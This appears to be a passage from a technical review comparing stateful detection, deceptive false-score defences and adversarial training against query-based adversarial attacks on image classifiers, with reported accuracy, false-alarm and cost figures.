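An attacker can get past a deceptive defence by ignoring the false scores it returns. Adversarial training and stateful detection don't rely on misleading the attacker, but both have drawbacks that deceptive defences avoid. The choice depends on which attackers the defender expects and what honest users will tolerate.

### How stateful detection works

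*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced the idea of detecting attacks by comparing queries with earlier ones. A query attack moves in small steps and tries points close to its current picture, so its successive queries resemble each other. *Blacklight* (2020) relies on the related fact that the finished picture must lie within the perturbation budget of the original, so the search must end among near-copies of it. Most honest queries are unrelated, so a service can look for attacks by keeping a compact record of past queries and checking each new one against it.

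The simplest detectors compare a new query with the most similar earlier one and flag it if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Legitimate queries can also exceed the threshold, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* treats this trade-off as fundamental to the approach.

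Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, look at whole groups of queries instead:

1. Turn each picture into a set of hash values, which change little when the picture changes slightly. The similarity of two pictures is the share of hash values they have in common.
2. Link each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless the similarity is too low to mean anything.
3. Add up the similarities on all the links in each connected group.
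4. Use a statistical test to pick out groups with unusually high totals. A small neural network then checks whether the group has the shape of an attack, and the service refuses further queries that belong to it.

As an invented example, suppose an attacker keeps each query's similarity to the closest earlier one at 0.3. A detector with a threshold of 0.8 would miss every query. But 50 such queries form a group with 49 links whose similarities add up to 14.7, whereas two almost identical holiday photographs have a total of about 0.9.

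Li and colleagues tested this on six attacks and four image datasets, with attack queries making up 1% of the traffic. On average, the system caught 96% of attack queries, raised false alarms on 0.04% of legitimate ones, and needed about 20 queries to detect an attack. On video frames of faces, where legitimate queries are similar to each other, it raised false alarms on 0.23% of them, compared with 32% for Blacklight and 24% for PIHA, which both compare single queries.

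They also tried an attack that adjusts its queries to avoid detection. It succeeded 4% of the time against their system, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. About half of its remaining successes came on CIFAR-10, where some attacks needed no more than ten queries.

Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, ignore the pictures and look at the changes between them. For three successive queries, their "delta similarity" is the cosine of the angle between the change from the first to the second and the change from the second to the third. An attack that estimates a gradient might add random patterns u₁, u₂ and u₃ to the same picture. With thousands of pixels, such patterns are almost exactly at right angles and have almost the same length, so

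$$\frac{(u_2-u_1)\cdot(u_3-u_2)}{\lVert u_2-u_1\rVert\;\lVert u_3-u_2\rVert} \;\approx\; \frac{-\lVert u\rVert^2}{2\,\lVert u\rVert^2} \;=\; -\frac{1}{2}$$

Park and colleagues found many values at −0.5 for HopSkipJump and a peak at −0.707 for NES. A value of −0.707 is expected when an attack tries each random pattern together with its opposite. The values for benign queries were widely scattered.

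Their detector makes a histogram of the last 256 values and passes it to a small neural network. It recognised sequences from six attacks at least 99% of the time, even on models and datasets it had not been trained on. But the histogram takes 258 queries to fill, and the newest label-only attacks often finish in far fewer.

In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026) tested both of these systems and a third, AdvQDet, and found that attacks tailored to a detector substantially reduce its detection rate. The near-perfect figures above therefore apply to attackers who don't know the detector, or who use one of the evasion methods its designers tested.

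### The three approaches side by side

The table uses AAA, DLD and luring as examples of deception, and Li and colleagues' system as the example of detection. The accuracy figures for adversarial training come from Chen and colleagues, who compared it with AAA.

| Question | Deception | Stateful detection | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which attackers does it address? | Those who follow the false signal | Those who send a series of related queries | Anyone who stays within the budget used in training, even with full access to the model |
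| Clean accuracy lost | None with AAA or DLD; 4 points on CIFAR-10 for users of a luring network | None, apart from honest queries refused by mistake | 8 points on CIFAR-10, 11 to 14 on ImageNet |
| Computing cost | About 0.15 ms more per picture with AAA; one extra network to train with luring | 2 to 15 ms per query, plus storage | Several times the usual training; nothing extra per query |
| False alarms | None with false scores; at least 10% on CIFAR-10 if the defender compares T with M | 0.04% on unrelated pictures, 0.23% on video frames | None |
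| If the attacker adapts | Protection can disappear | Detection rates fall | Some protection remains |
| Is anything guaranteed? | Limits on attackers who follow a fixed rule | No | No |

Adversarial training protects against the widest range of attacks because it changes where the model's weak points are. These include transfer attacks, which a stateful detector can miss because it works by comparing queries and a transfer attack may need only one.

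That coverage makes the model less accurate for honest users. Of 10,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, the adversarially trained model misclassifies about 780 more than the ordinary one. At Li and colleagues' average false-positive rate, a stateful detector would wrongly refuse about four. AAA wouldn't change any labels, but it would make some confidence scores misleading.

Detection takes more resources as traffic grows, because the service has to store and search past queries. Ali and colleagues cite an estimate that AdvQDet would need about 95 GB to cover a million users with 100 queries each. Li and colleagues limit this by clearing their records every 24 hours, but a patient attacker can then spread an attack over many days. They argue that such an attack would take 333 days on average, but that estimate is based on attacks that need far more queries than the newest ones.

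None of the three guarantees protection against every attack. The theorem for DLD limits an attacker's success only when the attacker follows the greedy rule and the picture meets the theorem's conditions. Adversarial training prepares a model for the worst changes that PGD finds during training, but a better attack may find worse ones. Certified defences, a separate family, can provide a proof that no change below a certain size alters the label, but they usually reduce accuracy further or need more computing time.

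### AAA against adversarial training

The most direct comparison between deception and robust training is Chen and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10. After Square attack made 2,500 queries per picture with a perturbation budget of 8/255, a model with AAA-linear had 80.59% accuracy, compared with 67.44% for an adversarially trained model of the same architecture.

Much of that 13-point lead existed before the attack began. The model with AAA started at 94.84% and the adversarially trained one at 87.02%, and the attack lowered their accuracy by 14 and 20 points respectively. On ImageNet, AAA's lead comes almost entirely from leaving clean accuracy unchanged. It finished 11 points ahead on WideResNet-50 and 14 points ahead on ResNeXt-101, and on each architecture the attack lowered both defended models' accuracy by nearly the same number of points.

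The loss of clean accuracy from robust training has also shrunk in some cases. Another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model in the same paper, which used extra training data and a larger network, had 91.5% clean accuracy and 69.7% after the attack.

The comparison covers only attackers who don't adapt, because Square attack followed the displayed scores as usual. Chen and colleagues tested reversed search only against AAA and with only 100 queries per picture. AAA kept 57% accuracy with the linear curve and 76% with the sine curve. With the same number of queries, the adversarially trained model had 78.3% accuracy under the ordinary attack, and reversing the search wouldn't help an attacker because that model doesn't alter its scores. Deception therefore loses its lead when each defence faces the more effective of these two attacks, even without the switching attack, which other researchers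 developed later.

A defender can use AAA and adversarial training together by running AAA on an adversarially trained model. The combination had 80.1% accuracy after 2,500 ordinary queries, about the same as AAA alone. It did better than either defence alone when the attacker used a kind of change that the training had not covered. With a large ℓ2 budget (2.5), accuracy was 25% for the adversarially trained model, 63% for AAA on an ordinary model and 74% for the combination.

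The combination should also better resist an attacker who ignores the scores, because a label-only search would have to cross the decision boundary of an adversarially trained model instead of an ordinary one. Chen and colleagues didn't test this. The full loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training remains, with clean accuracy at 87%.

### How robust current models are

*Defense That Attacks* (December 2025) gives figures for 36 adversarially trained ImageNet models, from small networks for phones to large vision transformers. The attacker had full access and ran PGD for 20 steps.

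| Perturbation budget | Least accurate model | Most accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 72% |
| 2/255 | 20% | 41% |
| 4/255 | 6% | 19% |

The models kept little accuracy at 4/255 partly because they were trained with a perturbation budget of only 2/255. They were also trained with free adversarial training, which saves computation by reusing each gradient calculation to update both the model and the perturbation. Training with more computation and a larger perturbation budget gives better results, so these figures show what adversarial training achieves with an ordinary amount of computation and are well below the best on record. Even so, an attacker with full access would usually leave an ImageNet model without robust training with almost no accuracy at these perturbation budgets.

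### Luring on an adversarially trained target

Bernhard and colleagues also combined luring with adversarial training. They first trained the classifier M on adversarial examples, then trained a luring network for it. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, M classified 85% of the attacked pictures correctly, compared with 30% when they used luring without adversarial training.

Bernhard and colleagues' results don't show that luring caused that 55-point gain, because they don't report how the adversarially trained M performs against transfer attacks without luring. Adversarial training may account for most of the gain, since attacks from ordinary surrogates rarely fool robust models. They could have separated the two effects by placing their C_E network, which imitates M's scores, in front of the same robust M.

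The robust M still classified 41% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly when it was attacked directly with PGD, using its own gradients. So robust training held up better against an attacker with full access to M than luring did against one who could reach only T. Robust training also did better on MNIST, at 82% against 69% for luring. On SVHN, luring alone was far ahead, at 81% against 45% for robust training. A stronger direct attack might lower the figures for robust training, but the attacker in these tests already had much more access than luring allows.

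The training lowered M's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 89% to 79%. In a system that compares T with M, the training would also lower the minimum false-alarm rate from about 10% to 5% on CIFAR-10 but raise it from about 5% to 10% on SVHN.

### Robust models as public decoys

A defender who publishes one model and hides another might want to make the public one robust as well, but *Defense That Attacks* reports that adversarially trained models can be better surrogates for an attacker.

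The paper tests attacks from four small surrogates, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, on eight larger targets of each kind. The attack was designed to transfer well between architectures and used a large perturbation budget of 16/255. Adversarially trained targets kept 48% accuracy on average against attacks from ordinary surrogates, but 13% against attacks from adversarially trained surrogates. For ordinary targets, the figures were 33% and 27%.

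The suggested explanation is that robust training changes which parts of a picture a model uses. In a photograph of an ostrich, the adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on the texture of the feathers and patches of background. Many models depend on recognising heads and legs, so a perturbation that disrupts those features is likely to fool more models. This explanation is based on a few example pictures, so it is less secure than the transfer results.

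The large effect on robust targets agrees with the studies by Fenaux and colleagues and by Djilani and colleagues, which also found that robust surrogates work well against robust targets. The small effect on ordinary targets conflicts with both studies, where robust surrogates did much worse than ordinary ones against ordinary models. The difference may come from the larger attack budget in *Defense That Attacks*, or from its surrogates' light training, which could have left them closer to ordinary models.

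The safest pairing in these results is an ordinary public model as the decoy and a robust hidden model as the target. If both are robust, an attack developed on the decoy is much more likely to work on the target. The choice of decoy has limited value, though, because an attacker can ignore it and download a robust surrogate from elsewhere.

Applying luring to a robust M doesn't follow this advice, since the public model T contains M. The 85% result suggests that the luring network still steers attacks in directions that do little harm to M, at least at half the perturbation budget used in *Defense That Attacks*. But nobody seems to have checked whether T then becomes a better surrogate for attacking other companies' robust models.

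### Could detection and deception help each other?

False scores can help a stateful detector, which works by comparing queries, because an attacker who follows them sends more queries. With the AAA-linear defence in place, Square attack used an average of 2,138 queries per CIFAR-10 image, out of a limit of 2,500. In Dashtbani and colleagues' tests, successful attacks on an undefended model needed about 115 queries.

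The extra queries make little difference if the detector works as well as Li and colleagues report, since it would notice either attack after about 20. They matter more when the attacker has learned to avoid detection most of the time. If each query has a chance q of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm in N queries is

$$1 - (1-q)^N$$

If each query has a probability q of 0.1% of raising an alarm, an attack of 115 queries has an 11% chance of raising at least one. The switching attack on AAA-sine needed 2,946 queries on average, which would raise that chance to 95%. These figures assume independent queries, but queries in a real attack are related, so they only illustrate how large the benefit could be.

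A stalled search might also be easier to recognise. An attacker who rejects every candidate keeps trying new changes to the same picture. If those changes are roughly independent and equally large, the delta similarity between successive queries will be close to −0.5, the value derived above. In a search that accepts every step, it will be close to zero. False scores that cause more rejections should therefore make the pattern clearer to a detector trained to detect it.

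However, the attacks that defeat false scores are mainly those that succeed almost at once, and Li and colleagues' system would miss many of them too. Successful Square attacks on GCD, for example, needed only 11 queries on average, and the system doesn't examine a group until it has more than 15. Blacklight would catch more of these attacks, since it usually flags Square attack at the second query, but it raises far more false alarms when honest users submit similar pictures.

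A detector also needs to receive the queries. If the luring network T runs on customers' devices, an attacker can search for an adversarial picture on one of them and contact the company only when sending the finished picture to M. Combining detection with luring would work only if the company hosts T itself or the devices report the queries they receive.

For image classifiers, nobody seems to have tested a stateful detector together with false scores or a luring network. Park and colleagues combined their detector with another stateful one, and Ali and colleagues combined AdvQDet with random cropping, which enlarges a randomly chosen part of each picture before classifying it. In Ali and colleagues' hardest test, cropping raised the share of queries that AdvQDet flagged from 53% to 68% and cut the attack's success rate from 75.5% to 49%. This is only indirect evidence about deception, because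 random cropping makes the scores unreliable without pointing them in a false direction. The evidence for language models is closer, since Zhao and colleagues tested fake successes together with filters that detect harmful requests or answers.

AdvQDet already includes a simple form of deception. When it flags a query, it repeats the label it gave to the most similar earlier picture instead of rejecting the query. The attacker gets a plausible answer that carries no information about the new picture.

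Repeating an earlier label when a query raises an alarm is risky for honest users if different classes look alike. Ali and colleagues tested AdvQDet on German traffic signs and counted how often a sign raised an alarm because it resembled a sign of another class. For signs with a speed limit of 80, this happened 99.5% of the time at one similarity threshold and 73% at a stricter one. A driver-assistance system that relied on the repeated label could report the wrong speed limit even without an attack.
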